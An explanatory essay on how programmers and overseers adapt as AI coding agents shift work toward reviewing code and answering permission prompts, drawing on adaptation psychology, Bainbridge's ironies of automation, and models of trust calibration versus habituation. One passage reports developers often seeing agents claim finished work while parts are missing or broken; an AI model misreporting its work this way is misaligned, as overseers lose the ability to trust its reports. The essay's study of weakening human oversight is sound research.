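# How workers and overseers adapt when AI changes their jobs and their supervision of machines

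## What AI changes at work, and three meanings of adapting

Adapting to a change at work can mean that people come to feel about their job as they did before, that they keep or regain the abilities it calls for, or that the habits and rules around them settle. Artificial intelligence (AI) brings two changes to adapt to, because it takes over part of a person's work and gives that person the new task of supervising the software. Economists have long studied how job loss and new machinery affect workers, and psychologists and engineers have long studied people who monitor automatic equipment such as aircraft autopilots. Language models, which are programs that produce text and computer code on request, have brought both situations into the same job.

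The change is clearest in programming. "We used to call it an engineer, now it is like a reviewer," the programmer Siddhant Khare told Business Insider. On his blog, quoted by Futurism, he wrote that he had shipped more code in the past quarter than in any other of his career, but had also felt more drained. He argues that AI makes code easier to produce but increases the burden of coordination, review and decisions, which people still have to handle. This is one person's account, and he chose to publish it, but others describe the same thing. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use AI coding tools. One wrote that going from writing code to mostly reviewing it had changed how fatigue felt over a long week.

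Khare is still a worker with output to deliver. He is also an overseer, meaning a person whose task is to monitor, approve, correct or stop an automated system. He does both jobs within the same hour, so time spent on one reduces the time left for the other.

### Code review and permission prompts

Programmers on a team usually don't edit the shared program directly. Each works on a copy and, when a change is ready, opens a *pull request*, a proposal to add the change to the shared version. The pull request includes a *diff*, which shows the lines added and removed. In code review, a colleague reads the diff and approves it, comments on it or sends it back. Once someone merges the change, it is part of the product. *The End of Code Review* (2026) traces code review back five decades, to formal inspections of code.

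A *coding agent* is an AI system that writes, runs and changes software over many steps with little instruction. People can check both its code, which they can read as a diff like anyone else's, and its actions, which may include running commands, opening files, installing software or connecting to outside services. Before some of these actions, the agent displays a *permission prompt* and waits for a person to approve or reject the action.

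Wu and colleagues point out that reviewing code works differently from answering a permission prompt, though the two can look much alike on a screen. A reviewer can come back to code later. A permission prompt concerns an action that has not happened yet, so the person has to predict its effects, often in the middle of another task. Those effects may never appear in the code. For example, a command can delete data, and opening a file can expose a secret.

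Developers who review their agents' code carefully do not seem to be more careful about approving the agents' actions. Of the 105 respondents who said they carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other respondents. That difference could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving without close review is not always careless, because some commands are familiar and harmless. The percentages are also self-reported and come from volunteers who do not represent developers in general.

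### What is different about the job

AI shifts the mix of tasks away from making things and towards directing and checking. Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed professional engineers in October 2024 and again in April 2025. In the second round, 82% said they spent less time writing code when they used AI. No single task changed significantly between the rounds, but the balance between verifying work (reviewing, testing, debugging) and creating it (designing, writing, restructuring) did. Among the 88 engineers who answered both times, the gap between the average ratings for the two kinds of work widened from 0.26 to 0.53 of a point on a five-point scale. This shift was modest, but it followed a larger one that had mostly happened before the study began.

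Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, found a similar pattern among its own staff. The 132 engineers and researchers it surveyed used Claude in about 60% of their work, yet more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of it, so people still have to supervise the rest. One engineer quoted in Interview Query's *Inside Anthropic* said that reviewing and revising now took up over 70% of the job.

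AI also changes the pace of work, and more sharply. Anthropic counted a 67% rise in merged pull requests per engineer per day when its engineers adopted Claude Code, its coding agent. Fortune (2026) reported that Boris Cherny, who heads Claude Code and so has an obvious interest in it, wrote in January 2026 that he had shipped 22 pull requests in one day and 27 the day before, all written by Claude. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who went from committing a few hundred lines of code a week to between 10,000 and 20,000. Reading all of that code would take a full forty-hour week at 250 to 500 lines an hour. Of Wu and colleagues' respondents, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up.

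When people's work changes, so do the skills they practise. Anthropic's engineers reported taking on work outside their specialities, and some feared losing the deeper skills they needed for writing and critiquing code. Losing the ability to critique code matters more for oversight, because people who learned to spot faults by writing code may lose that ability after years without writing any.

Roughly a fifth of workers are at least somewhat concerned that AI may replace their job within five years, according to Makridis's *The Organizational Transmission of AI* (2026). Gallup reports that frequent users of AI are twice as likely to fear displacement. That does not mean that using AI causes the fear, because people may use it most in the occupations where it can do most of the work.

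The last change is the duty to check a machine, which can be demanding even when the overall workload falls. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 83% said that agents had reduced their workload. Yet 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding, and half of all respondents were in both groups. Half also agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

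### How many people this concerns

Most workers are not in Khare's position. According to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a running measure of AI use among US employees, 16% used AI daily in their role in August 2026, 32% used it at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year. In the technology industry, 44% used it daily. Coding agents have spread fast among programmers. Wu and colleagues cite surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for developers, in which 31% reported using agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, although the later survey was smaller.

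Outside programming, the change looks smaller. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent users spend less time searching and writing, and that most of them notice no change in mental effort. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp) reports that the most common uses are writing, research and problem-solving. In May 2026, only 14% of employees in organisations that had brought in AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done there. Researchers can observe people supervising AI in most detail in programming, but programming is a poor guide to the average office.

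### Feelings, abilities and care, and norms

Whether someone like Khare has adapted depends on what one measures. The obvious choice is his feelings, such as tiredness, satisfaction and worry about the future. The *baseline* of a feeling, skill or practice is its level before the change. Psychologists call it *hedonic adaptation* when feelings return towards baseline while the new conditions remain.

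Abilities and care are distinct from how people feel. Ability here means what a person can do with the agent switched off, such as writing a difficult piece of code or finding the flaw in someone else's. Care, or *scrutiny*, is the effort an overseer puts into checking, beyond being present and clicking approve. Bad work can get through because a skilled reviewer stops looking or because a diligent one forgets what to look for, and asking people how they feel will not reveal either problem.

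Norms are what people expect of one another and what organisations require, such as how many pull requests make a normal day, whether anyone may approve code without reading it, and whether managers count reviewing as work. Some norms change before the people expected to follow them are persuaded. One of Wu and colleagues' respondents complained that AI was adding more work than it solved, and that developers were under heavy pressure to use it anyway.

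Feelings, abilities and norms need not change together. Feelings can also conflict with each other. About a quarter of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed both that agents had made coding more enjoyable and that agents had reduced their satisfaction with the work. Vella and Blincoe's engineers consistently judged themselves more productive while their experience of the work got worse, especially their concentration and mental load. An engineer at Anthropic compared trusting Claude Code to trusting Google Maps, at first only on unfamiliar routes and eventually on the daily commute, taking whatever turn the app suggested. The engineer sounds entirely at ease, and that ease comes from having stopped checking. Whether this is good depends on how reliable the system is. Researchers call matching reliance to reliability *trust calibration*.

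Adaptation is most misleading when a person feels normal again because the standard for what is normal has changed. Suppose a team used to read every line of code before approving it. Then AI agents increase the volume tenfold, and for some months a reviewer feels uneasy about approving code she has only skimmed. Two years later everyone skims, nobody expects anything else, and her unease has gone. A wellbeing survey would show that she has recovered, but she feels better partly because the whole team, including her, now checks code less carefully. Her *reference point*, the level she treats as normal and judges the present against, has shifted with the team's norm.

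*The End of Code Review*, an opinion paper, argues that agents can now meet every stated goal of review faster than people can, and that people should read only high-stakes work such as security-critical code and lasting design decisions. If so, the reviewer in the example has only given up a chore. But in the summer of 2026, 41% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they often saw agents claim to have finished while parts were missing or broken, so someone still has to check that kind of work.

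Shifting reference points also affect measurements. Vella and Blincoe asked engineers whether they spent more or less time on each task when using AI, and they caution that an unchanged answer means the engineers' judgement is unchanged, though their hours may have changed. In the second round, many participants described as ordinary what first-round participants had described as new.

### Paths over time, and how to tell them apart

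After a disruption, a feeling, a skill or a norm can return to baseline, settle at a new level, or keep drifting. Suppose researchers plant faults in code, and a reviewer catches 80 of every 100 before her team adopts an agent and 60 three months afterwards. If she catches 78 after a year and 80 after two, she has returned to baseline. If she catches 60 both times, she has settled at a new level. If she catches 50 and then 42, she is drifting, perhaps because her attention to repeated prompts keeps fading, which psychologists call *habituation*. The three-month result can't show which of these will happen, and without the result from before adoption, nobody would know that her performance had dropped.

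So the first requirement is a measurement from before the change, which studies of AI at work often lack. All of Vella and Blincoe's participants already used AI when the study began. Anthropic asked its staff to recall how much they had used Claude a year earlier, which is weaker evidence than asking them at the time. Comparing AI users with non-users does not solve the problem, because the two groups differed to begin with. Jones (2026) reports in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* that AI users are more likely to already hold good jobs.

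Measuring the same people repeatedly solves part of this problem. Makridis used a Gallup panel of more than 30,000 US employees surveyed between 2023 and early 2026. In the pooled data, the link between frequent AI use and engagement (involvement in the job) was 0.213 standard deviations stronger when the employer had a clear AI strategy. When he compared people with their own earlier answers instead of with one another, that figure fell by more than two thirds, to 0.064.

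*Factors Impacting Developer Efficiency* (2026) followed software developers over time and found that organisational obstacles persisted while technical ones rose and fell. Single surveys taken at different times would therefore have supported opposite conclusions about the same obstacle.

*U.S. Employee Engagement Below 30% for First Time in 15 Years* (Harter, 2026) reports a decline in how clearly employees know what their employers expect of them. AI spread over the same years, but much else changed too, so a before-and-after series can't show whether AI caused the decline. Isolating AI's effect would require a comparison with similar workers whom AI had not reached.

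AI at work also keeps changing, which makes adaptation harder to judge. In the six months between Vella and Blincoe's two rounds, 82% of the engineers changed the combination of tools they used. Anthropic found that Claude Code went from taking about 10 actions without human input to about 20, also within six months. A series of partial recoveries, each cut short by a new tool, may therefore look like steady drift. Improvement can also be mistaken for adaptation. If agents become more reliable, checking them gets easier, and people may feel better without having adjusted to anything.

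Researchers or an employer can learn the most by taking the AI away and measuring again. If the reviewer who now catches 60 faults catches 80 in comparable code once the agent is gone, her ability was intact, and the volume of work or her trust in the agent had been lowering her count. If she still catches 60, the loss has persisted after its cause was removed. Measurements taken while the agent is running cannot distinguish these two cases.

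Balepur and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in an experiment that *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* summarises. People with a coding agent did better on an initial programming task but understood the code less well, and most of their advantage disappeared when they later had to extend it without the agent. The experiment measured people's understanding of one piece of software. Testing whether skills built over years fade in the same way would require taking the agent away for longer, from people who already had those skills.

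## Theories of how feelings and expectations adjust

An employee who loses an AI tool after six months returns to her original working conditions, but she may feel differently about them because she has got used to working with the tool. Psychologists have several theories of how people get used to things, most of them older than language models. These theories are based on studies of weights, noise, prison, illness, bereavement and income, so applying them to AI at work relies on analogy.

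### Adaptation levels and the hedonic treadmill

In the 1940s a psychologist named Helson proposed that people judge a stimulus, such as the heaviness of a weight in the hand, against an *adaptation level*, a reference point set by past experience at which the stimulus provokes no response. *Hedonic Adaptation* (Frederick and Loewenstein, 1999), a review of how and when feelings fade, presents his model, in which the adaptation level is the average of the levels a person has met so far and the response depends on the gap between the present level and that average. When conditions stop changing, the average moves towards the present level and the gap shrinks, so good things please less and bad things hurt less.

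A plain average turned out to be too simple. Sarris found that extreme weights moved people's judgements less than Helson's model predicts. Parducci argued that people also notice where a value falls within the range they have seen, and how it ranks. Take a salesman who earns $0, $95, $100, $100 and then $90. The $90 is far above the midpoint of his range ($50) but below his median ($95), so he has reason to be both pleased and disappointed. As Frederick and Loewenstein point out, neither model explicitly accounts for time, although a fancy dinner last week surely affects how someone judges tonight's more than one a year ago.

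Brickman and Campbell extended the idea from perception to happiness in 1971. *Beyond the Hedonic Treadmill* (Diener, Lucas and Scollon, 2006) summarises their argument that emotions adjust to circumstances much as the nose adjusts to a smell. People react briefly to good and bad events and then return to neutral. They keep striving because they wrongly believe that the next goal or relationship will make them permanently happier, which is why Brickman and Campbell compared life to a treadmill.

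In a 1978 study by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman, 22 lottery winners rated their life satisfaction at 4.0 on a five-point scale, against 3.8 for a control group. People paralysed in accidents within the past year rated their happiness at 2.96, which many readers took as evidence of remarkable adaptation.

### The model in numbers

Many later researchers have used a formula that gives recent experience more weight. The feeling, *F*, is the present condition, *X*, minus the reference point, *R*, so *F* = *X* − *R*. Each month the reference point moves by *a* × (*X* − *R*), which closes a fixed share, *a*, of the previous month's gap.

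Suppose an engineer has completed 10 tasks a week for so long that 10 feels normal. An AI tool raises her output to 15, and her reference point closes, say, 20% of the gap each month. Six months later her employer withdraws the tool, and her output drops back to 10.

| Months since the AI arrived | Tasks a week | Reference point | Feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 10.0 | +5.0 |
| 1 | 15 | 11.0 | +4.0 |
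| 3 | 15 | 12.4 | +2.6 |
| 6, before the withdrawal | 15 | 13.7 | +1.3 |
| 6, after the withdrawal | 10 | 13.7 | −3.7 |
| 9 | 10 | 11.9 | −1.9 |
| 12 | 10 | 11.0 | −1.0 |

The gain she feels shrinks from 5 to about 1.3, although she still completes 15 tasks. After the withdrawal, she is about 3.7 below her reference point, even though her conditions are the same as at the start, when she felt neither good nor bad about them.

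In this model, her feeling returns to normal because her expectations rise. It has fallen by 3.7 because her reference point has risen by 3.7. If the model is right, a survey taken when her enthusiasm was almost gone would also show that she now needs nearly 14 tasks a week to feel she is doing normally. Likewise, if the AI had made her work more tedious, getting used to the tedium would mean expecting less of the job.

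The pleasure and the pain also cancel out, as the treadmill idea implies. Her monthly feelings add up to about +18.4 while she has the tool and eventually to −18.4 after she loses it. The totals cancel for any constant share and any length of time with the tool, as long as her reference point ends where it began. But Frederick and Loewenstein mention a proposal by Strahilevitz and Loewenstein that people adapt faster to improvements than to deteriorations. If the engineer closed only 10% of the gap each month after the loss, she would still be about 2 below her reference point six months later, and the pain would add up to twice the earlier pleasure.

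### What happens to expectations after a withdrawal

The model therefore predicts a sharp reaction to losing the tool, followed by recovery. An engineer who declines to work without AI soon after losing it largely fits this prediction, because going without it now feels like a loss. Two years later, at an adjustment rate of 20% a month, her expectations should be back down to about 10, and almost none of that loss should remain.

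If they have not, something other than this process must be holding them up, or her conditions did not go back to what they were. She may have lost skill, for example. Suppose that after a period with the tool she can complete only 8 tasks a week unaided. Her feeling drops to −5.7 at first, then returns to zero as her reference point settles at 8, even though she has not regained the lost ability.

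Other people's demands can also hold expectations up. If her manager still wants 15 tasks and she judges herself by that number, she stays 5 below it as long as the target stands. *Economic growth and the human lot*, an article on the economics of happiness, uses a similar mechanism to explain why average happiness in the United States stayed roughly constant while incomes rose. In its account, growth makes people happier but also raises their aspirations, which makes them less happy. Society sets those aspirations, especially through the incomes of the people they compare themselves with. Similarly, a target that depends on colleagues or clients won't fall just because one engineer's output has.

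New rules change the working conditions themselves. If a team abolished a testing stage or moved a reviewer elsewhere while it had the AI, taking the AI away leaves the engineer worse off than at the start. The comparison with baseline is then invalid, regardless of how the engineer's feelings and expectations have adjusted.

There is also evidence that a reference point can stick without any such help. Parducci reports from the memoirs of Russian émigrés who lost their wealth in the 1917 revolution that they felt poor for the rest of their lives, because they kept comparing their lives with their former wealth. Memoirs are selective evidence, but no formula that keeps averaging in the recent past can produce this pattern. Frederick and Loewenstein suspect that people may also have more than one reference point. In their example, a woman whose salary goes from $20,000 to $50,000 and then,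 after a transfer, to $40,000 probably compares it sometimes with the first figure and sometimes with the second, and feels differently each time. An engineer back at 10 tasks might likewise remember both the years when 10 was normal and the six months when it wasn't.

### Set points, and the case against them

Brickman and Campbell proposed that everyone returns to the same neutral level of happiness. In a later version, set-point theory, each person has their own level, determined by genes and personality. Events push people above or below it for a while, and adaptation brings them back. If that were the whole truth, AI would have little long-run effect on how workers feel.

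Diener and colleagues accept part of this picture. Personality predicts wellbeing better than any single demographic fact does, and identical twins raised apart are much more alike in wellbeing than fraternal twins raised apart. But the level to which people tend to return is not neutral, since 80% of respondents in a large international survey called themselves very or quite happy. People also have more than one such level, so they can adapt in one part of life and not in another. In an eight-year Australian panel, changes in satisfaction with work and with marriage correlated at only 0.48, so at most a quarter of the variation in one went with variation in the other.

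The most damaging finding for set-point theory is that a person's usual level of life satisfaction can change. Fujita and Diener followed a representative sample of Germans for 17 years and compared each person's first five years with the last five. Average life satisfaction had changed significantly for 24% of them, and by about two standard deviations or more for 9%. In the same panel, people who married were, on average, briefly more satisfied and then returned to their earlier level. Widows and widowers took about eight years to come close to their earlier level, but did not fully reach it. Divorce and unemployment also had lasting effects.

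Studies of disability once supplied the best-known evidence for adaptation but now count against it. Diener and colleagues calculated from the 1978 data that the paralysed participants were about 0.75 standard deviations less happy than the controls, which most psychologists would consider a large difference. The 1978 study also had no measurements from before the accidents. Two later national panels did have earlier measurements, and in them people whom the authorities certified as fully disabled fell 1.2 standard deviations below their own earlier satisfaction. Although these people were usually not miserable and felt better than outsiders expect, they recovered very little over the following seven years or so.

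An average can hide lasting differences between people. Germans as a group adapted to marriage, but those who had reacted most positively were still above their baseline many years later, and others had settled below theirs, so the two groups cancelled out. The average for AI users could likewise return to its old level while, for example, engineers who like directing agents stay above their baseline and engineers who miss writing code stay below theirs.

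In *Explaining happiness*, Easterlin (2003) argues that marriage, divorce and serious disability have lasting effects on happiness, while extra income does not, because people get used to it and compare themselves with others. It isn't obvious whether the effects of a change in job content would last. Higher output seems similar to extra income, but losing the part of the job one enjoyed may be more like the events with lasting effects.

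Frederick and Loewenstein suggest adding a constant to the formula for an experience's inherent value, because some experiences are pleasant or unpleasant whatever one compares them with. An average pizza, for example, is still nice to eat. Adaptation then takes the person back to the constant, which need not be zero. If an engineer finds reviewing inherently less satisfying than writing, moving her from writing to reviewing lowers the constant, and getting used to 15 tasks a week will not raise it again.

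Happiness ratings can also make adaptation look more complete than it is. Someone who is paralysed and someone who is not may both rate their happiness at 80 out of 100, while the first is comparing their life with those of other paralysed people, or with the despair just after the accident. Frederick and Loewenstein call this *scale norming*. Researchers have tried to avoid the problem by measuring behaviour. In one study, veterans with more severe past injuries kept a finger in painfully hot water for 58 seconds, compared with 27 seconds for the less severely injured. This suggests that the more severely injured veterans felt less pain, but they may only have believed that people should tolerate more of it.

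*Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being*, a review chapter, reports that researchers now widely accept that most people's happiness is fairly stable but that lasting changes do occur. Researchers agree less about what adaptation is. *The Many Faces of Hedonic Adaptation* argues that they have modelled it too closely on how the senses adapt, and that judgement, background assumptions, ways of coping and a person's surroundings also matter. If so, the single fixed share in the worked example represents several processes that may run at different speeds.

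### Attending, reacting, explaining, adapting

The formula also doesn't specify which reference point a person will use or why her attention moves on. Wilson and Gilbert (2008) raised both objections to the older theories in *Explaining Away* and proposed their own model. In it, people *attend* to events that matter to them and that they do not yet understand. They *react* emotionally, then try to *explain* the event by working out what happened, why, and what it means for their goals and how they see themselves. Once they succeed, they *adapt*, meaning they think about the event less often and feel less when they do.

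Their example is a student who fails a test. He soon forgets the failure if it is unimportant because he can drop his lowest mark, or already explained because he knows he never studied. If he needs the course to graduate and thought he had done well, he will keep thinking about the failure until he has made sense of it. Similarly, a programmer whose job has turned into reviewing would have to settle whether she is still an engineer and what her years of practice are worth before her attention moved on. Knowing that an agent now writes the code does not answer those questions.

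The main evidence comes from a study of uncertainty by Wiggins and colleagues, in which people with a parent who had Huntington's disease, a fatal inherited illness, took a genetic test. Those who learned they probably had the gene were upset at first, but a year later they were back at their earlier level of wellbeing and as happy as those who had received good news. People with inconclusive results were significantly worse off than either group. Wilson and Gilbert suspect that the people with inconclusive results thought about the disease more often, but this is their interpretation.

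Their most distinctive prediction is that explaining a pleasant event also shortens the pleasure it brings. They showed people an uplifting film about a real football player, followed by two equally happy accounts of his later life, and told only some of them which account was true. Five minutes later, those who had not been told were in a better mood and reported having thought more about the accounts. An effect measured after five minutes may not hold over a year of working with a new tool. Two years before this version of the theory appeared, Diener and colleagues noted that nobody had yet rigorously tested whether attention theories of this kind could predict who adapts and how much.

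People can partly explain an event to themselves before it happens, and they generally cope better with a death they saw coming than with a sudden one. By that logic, an employer who plans to withdraw an AI tool should tell workers beforehand. But a warning can come too early. Rats that saw a light ten seconds before each electric shock showed less stress than rats given no signal, while rats that saw it half an hour before showed more.

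### When people do not get used to things

Noise is the standard example of something people fail to get used to. Weinstein interviewed first-year students in dormitories at the start and end of the year and found that noise annoyed them more by the end. He also interviewed residents four months and sixteen months after a new highway opened near them. They were just as irritated the second time, and the share who thought they would never adjust had grown from 30% to 52%. Frederick and Loewenstein suggest that variability may be the reason, since people might get used to a constant drone but not to motorcycles passing at random moments. An agent that interrupts a programmer at unpredictable points to ask for permission seems similarly hard to get used to.

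Uncertainty about a loss also slows adaptation, because even a little hope can keep a person from facing it. Frederick and Loewenstein argue that someone who is 100% sure of a bad outcome may end up better off than someone who is 95% sure. For instance, relatives of soldiers missing in action adapt poorly, and proof of a death helps families in the long run. Roughly one worker in five worries about being replaced by AI within five years, and these workers face a similar uncertainty. If the theory is right, their worry could persist for years even if they never lose their jobs.

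People with progressive diseases such as multiple sclerosis often feel worse over time. Frederick and Loewenstein point out that they may still be adapting, but more slowly than the illness brings new impairments.

The worked example shows how this could happen with AI. Suppose the tool's improvements add one task a week to the engineer's output every month. With a 20% share, the gain she feels climbs to 5 and stays there, because each month's improvement exactly replaces what she has got used to. If the improvements stop, the feeling fades, although her output is higher than ever. Suppose instead that her manager's demands rise by one task a week every month, and she feels each increase as a strain. Her feeling falls to −5 and stays there as long as the increases continue. She would look incapable of adapting to a researcher who surveyed her each year, even though her reference point would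 be rising by one task a week every month.

AI at work is more like a series of changes than a single event such as winning a lottery. Most of the engineers Vella and Blincoe studied changed their combination of tools within six months, so what they had learned about one set may not have applied to the next. Wilson and Gilbert's account implies that each significant change makes people start explaining their situation again, so their feelings last longer. This applies to both excitement and dread, and may partly explain why the same people report enjoying agents and being worn out by them.

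Expectations about the future also affect how people judge the present. Van Praag and his colleagues estimated from British data that the income people regard as just sufficient depends on this year's income with a weight of 0.75, last year's with 0.16 and next year's with 0.09. The last figure is probably too low, because the researchers had to use people's later earnings in place of their expected earnings. Prisoners often find the final days of a sentence the hardest, apparently because they have begun to compare their cells with freedom. If managers promise that AI will soon take over the tedious half of a job, employees may start comparing the present with that promise and feel worse off before anything has changed.

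Frederick and Loewenstein distinguish two ways a reaction can weaken. The person's reference point can shift, or the person can become less sensitive altogether, which they call *desensitization*. They illustrate the first with a prisoner in a seven-foot cell. On arrival he is so miserable that a nine-foot cell would seem hardly any better. Once he is used to the small cell, he is happier and cares much more about getting the larger one. A desensitized prisoner is no longer miserable either, but he has stopped caring about the difference. An overseer who no longer feels uneasy about an agent's mistakes could be in either state. If her reference point has shifted, she should still notice when the agent makes more mistakes than usual. If she has become desensitized, she may not. She would give the same answer in both cases if asked how worried she feels.

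## Theories of how supervision and working habits adjust

Automation researchers have mostly studied what overseers do rather than how they feel. Their theories came from industrial plants and cockpits, where people watched automatic controllers do the routine work. Watching an AI agent is a similar job, so these theories probably apply to it better than theories based on lottery winners do. But unlike an autopilot, a coding agent doesn't choose its next step by following rules that its designers wrote down.

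### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) argues that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable will try to do without them, but can automate only the tasks he knows how to automate. The operators are left with the rest, which usually means watching for trouble and taking over when it comes. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about plants where operators in a control room keep an industrial process within limits.

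Taking over from an automated system requires skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, whereas novices overshoot and the output swings around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching the system may have become a novice again. Something has probably already gone wrong by the time she has to step in, so she needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual. But she is out of practice, and she has the extra work of correcting her own clumsy adjustments. She may not be able to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from something she did.

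Knowledge fades without use, and people recall best what they use often. They learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens, which a classroom can't replace. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Software teams may likewise be relying on the skills of engineers who learned by writing their own code.

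Operators also need to know what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time, and neither does a programmer whose agent interrupts her for permission to run a command.

Watching a machine is harder than it seems. Research going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm is therefore needed, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Requiring operators to keep a written log doesn't solve the attention problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

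Bainbridge thought another irony more serious. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then asks the operator to check those decisions. She can't check them as they happen, because the computer is faster and takes more into account. She can only judge whether they look acceptable overall, and it is unclear what she should base that on if the company automated the job because human judgement wasn't good enough. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. Checking code is less hopeless, because a reviewer can read it at her own speed and run tests on it. Answering an AI agent's permission prompts is closer to the case Bainbridge described.

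Bainbridge also described a plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She linked this to the value people place on skill, which gives them status and confidence that they could cope in an emergency. Without that skill, the job is boring but carries great responsibility. The managers did not want this adaptation, although it probably kept the operators in practice. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), which revisits Bainbridge's article, argues that her field tends to treat such variability in what people do as a liability, even though few of the field's solutions would work without it.

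Bainbridge proposed letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, since a controller that keeps compensating for a fault can hide it until nobody can correct it. If people have to follow a computer's decisions in detail, she argued, the computer must make them at a pace and by methods that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. She suggested that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training, because the work itself gives operators so little practice.

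### Complacency and bias

Bainbridge's bored operator has too little to do, but people also monitor machines less when they have too much to do. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed experiments and found that *automation complacency*, meaning reduced monitoring of a system that has usually worked, occurs when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. People who use AI agents are normally in this situation, because they hand over work so that they can do something else in the meantime.

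*Automation bias* means accepting a system's output over other available evidence. It produces errors of omission, where a person does nothing because the system gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows bad advice. A code reviewer makes an error of omission if she overlooks a missing feature because the automatic tests passed, and an error of commission if she deletes working code because the agent labeled it unused.

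Parasuraman and Manzey argued that complacency and bias overlap, and that both depend on where people direct their attention. Researchers had usually treated them as separate problems. They found both in experts and in beginners. Simple practice did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented bias, which also affected teams. These findings suggest that reviewers may not become more careful with experience. However, the studies are older than today's language models, and better training than simple practice might still reduce complacency.

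The word "complacency" also implies a fault, but someone who checks a machine less often after watching it work correctly a thousand times may simply have learned that it is reliable.

### When checking less makes sense

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, reviewed research on trust in fields from organisational studies to neuroscience. They argue that trust guides how far people rely on a system that is too complicated to understand completely. They call it *misuse* when people rely on a system where they shouldn't, and *disuse* when people reject abilities that it does have. Too much checking can also lower performance. Bainbridge cites a study in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

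The right amount of checking depends on how reliable the system is and how much harm a mistake does. Suppose a reviewer spends 5 minutes checking each change an agent makes, a check catches 80% of defects, and a missed defect takes 100 minutes to repair later. If *p* is the probability that a change contains a defect, a check saves an average of *p* × 0.8 × 100, or 80*p*, minutes of repairs. Checking saves time overall only if 80*p* is more than 5, which means a defect rate above 6.25%, or one change in 16.

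She starts by expecting 1 defect in 10 changes. Suppose she holds that belief about as firmly as someone who has seen ten changes, one of them defective. Each clean check adds one change to the count and no defects, so after *n* clean checks her estimate is 1/(10 + *n*). After six it is 1/16, the break-even rate. After seven it is 1/17, or 5.9%, and she stops checking.

If a missed defect wastes 10,000 minutes, about a month of someone's working time, checking is worthwhile as long as at least one change in 1,600 has a defect, and she stops after about 1,590 clean checks. At 20 changes a day, that takes about four months. In the case with the smaller loss, she stops on the first morning.

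| Clean checks so far | Estimated defect rate | Minutes a 5-minute check saves if a miss costs 100 | Minutes it saves if a miss costs 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 8.0 | 800 |
| 7 | 5.9% | 4.7 | 471 |
| 100 | 0.9% | 0.7 | 73 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.08 | 7.9 |
| 1,590 | 0.06% | 0.05 | 5.0 |

The exact numbers depend on her assumptions. Because her checks miss a fifth of defects, a clean result is weaker evidence than the simple count implies, and correcting for this moves the stopping points to 8 and roughly 1,990. Her initial belief matters more. If she held it as firmly as someone who had seen 10 defects in 100 changes, she would need 61 clean checks in the low-cost case and about 15,900 in the high-cost one.

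This is trust calibration, and it explains why checking can fall without any lapse of attention. But even a sensible reviewer can be wrong. If the agent's true defect rate is still 10%, each check comes back clean 92% of the time, so there is a 56% chance of seven clean checks in a row. More than half of such reviewers would stop checking an agent that was as unreliable as they had feared. An unchecked change takes 10 minutes on average and a checked one takes 7, so stopping would lose them 3 minutes per change.

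### Habituation, and how to tell the difference

Habituation can also reduce checking, but it depends on repetition rather than the stakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each permission prompt lowers a person's attention to the next by 1%. She gives the eighth prompt 93% of her original attention, the hundred-and-first 37%, and the thousandth almost none. Whatever the rate, a prompt to delete a customer database would get no more attention than a prompt to list the files in a folder at the same point in the sequence. If missing an error would waste 10,000 minutes, a calibrated reviewer would still check the thousandth change.

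Both explanations predict that people approve more over time, so a rising approval rate in the logs of a deployed system fits either. More specific observations can separate them:

| Observation | Trust calibration predicts | Habituation predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Checking where a mistake would be very costly | It stays high much longer than elsewhere | It falls as fast as elsewhere |
| Checking after the person sees the system make more errors | It increases again | It stays low |
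| Effort put into each remaining check | It stays about the same, though there are fewer checks | It falls, though the person still clicks through every prompt |

None of these tests is perfect. A person can take more care when the stakes are high only if she can tell that they are, and a dangerous command may look harmless. Approving familiar commands without a close look is consistent with calibration only if the person is right about which ones are harmless.

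When errors increase, a calibrated reviewer quickly resumes checking, provided she sees them. If something makes her check an eighth change and she finds a defect, her estimate of the defect rate rises to 2 in 18, or 11%. She then starts checking again and stops after 15 more clean checks.

Effort per check is harder to interpret, because a short look may be enough. Suppose a 2-minute glance catches half of all defects, a 5-minute full check catches 80%, and a missed defect takes 100 minutes to fix. At a defect rate of 5%, a glance saves 2.5 minutes on average and is worth doing, while a full check saves only 4 minutes and is not. So a calibrated reviewer could move from full checks to glances and then to no checks as the defect rate falls. But she would still fully check changes where a mistake would cause a month of extra work, so falling effort is stronger evidence of habituation if it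 also happens in high-stakes reviews.

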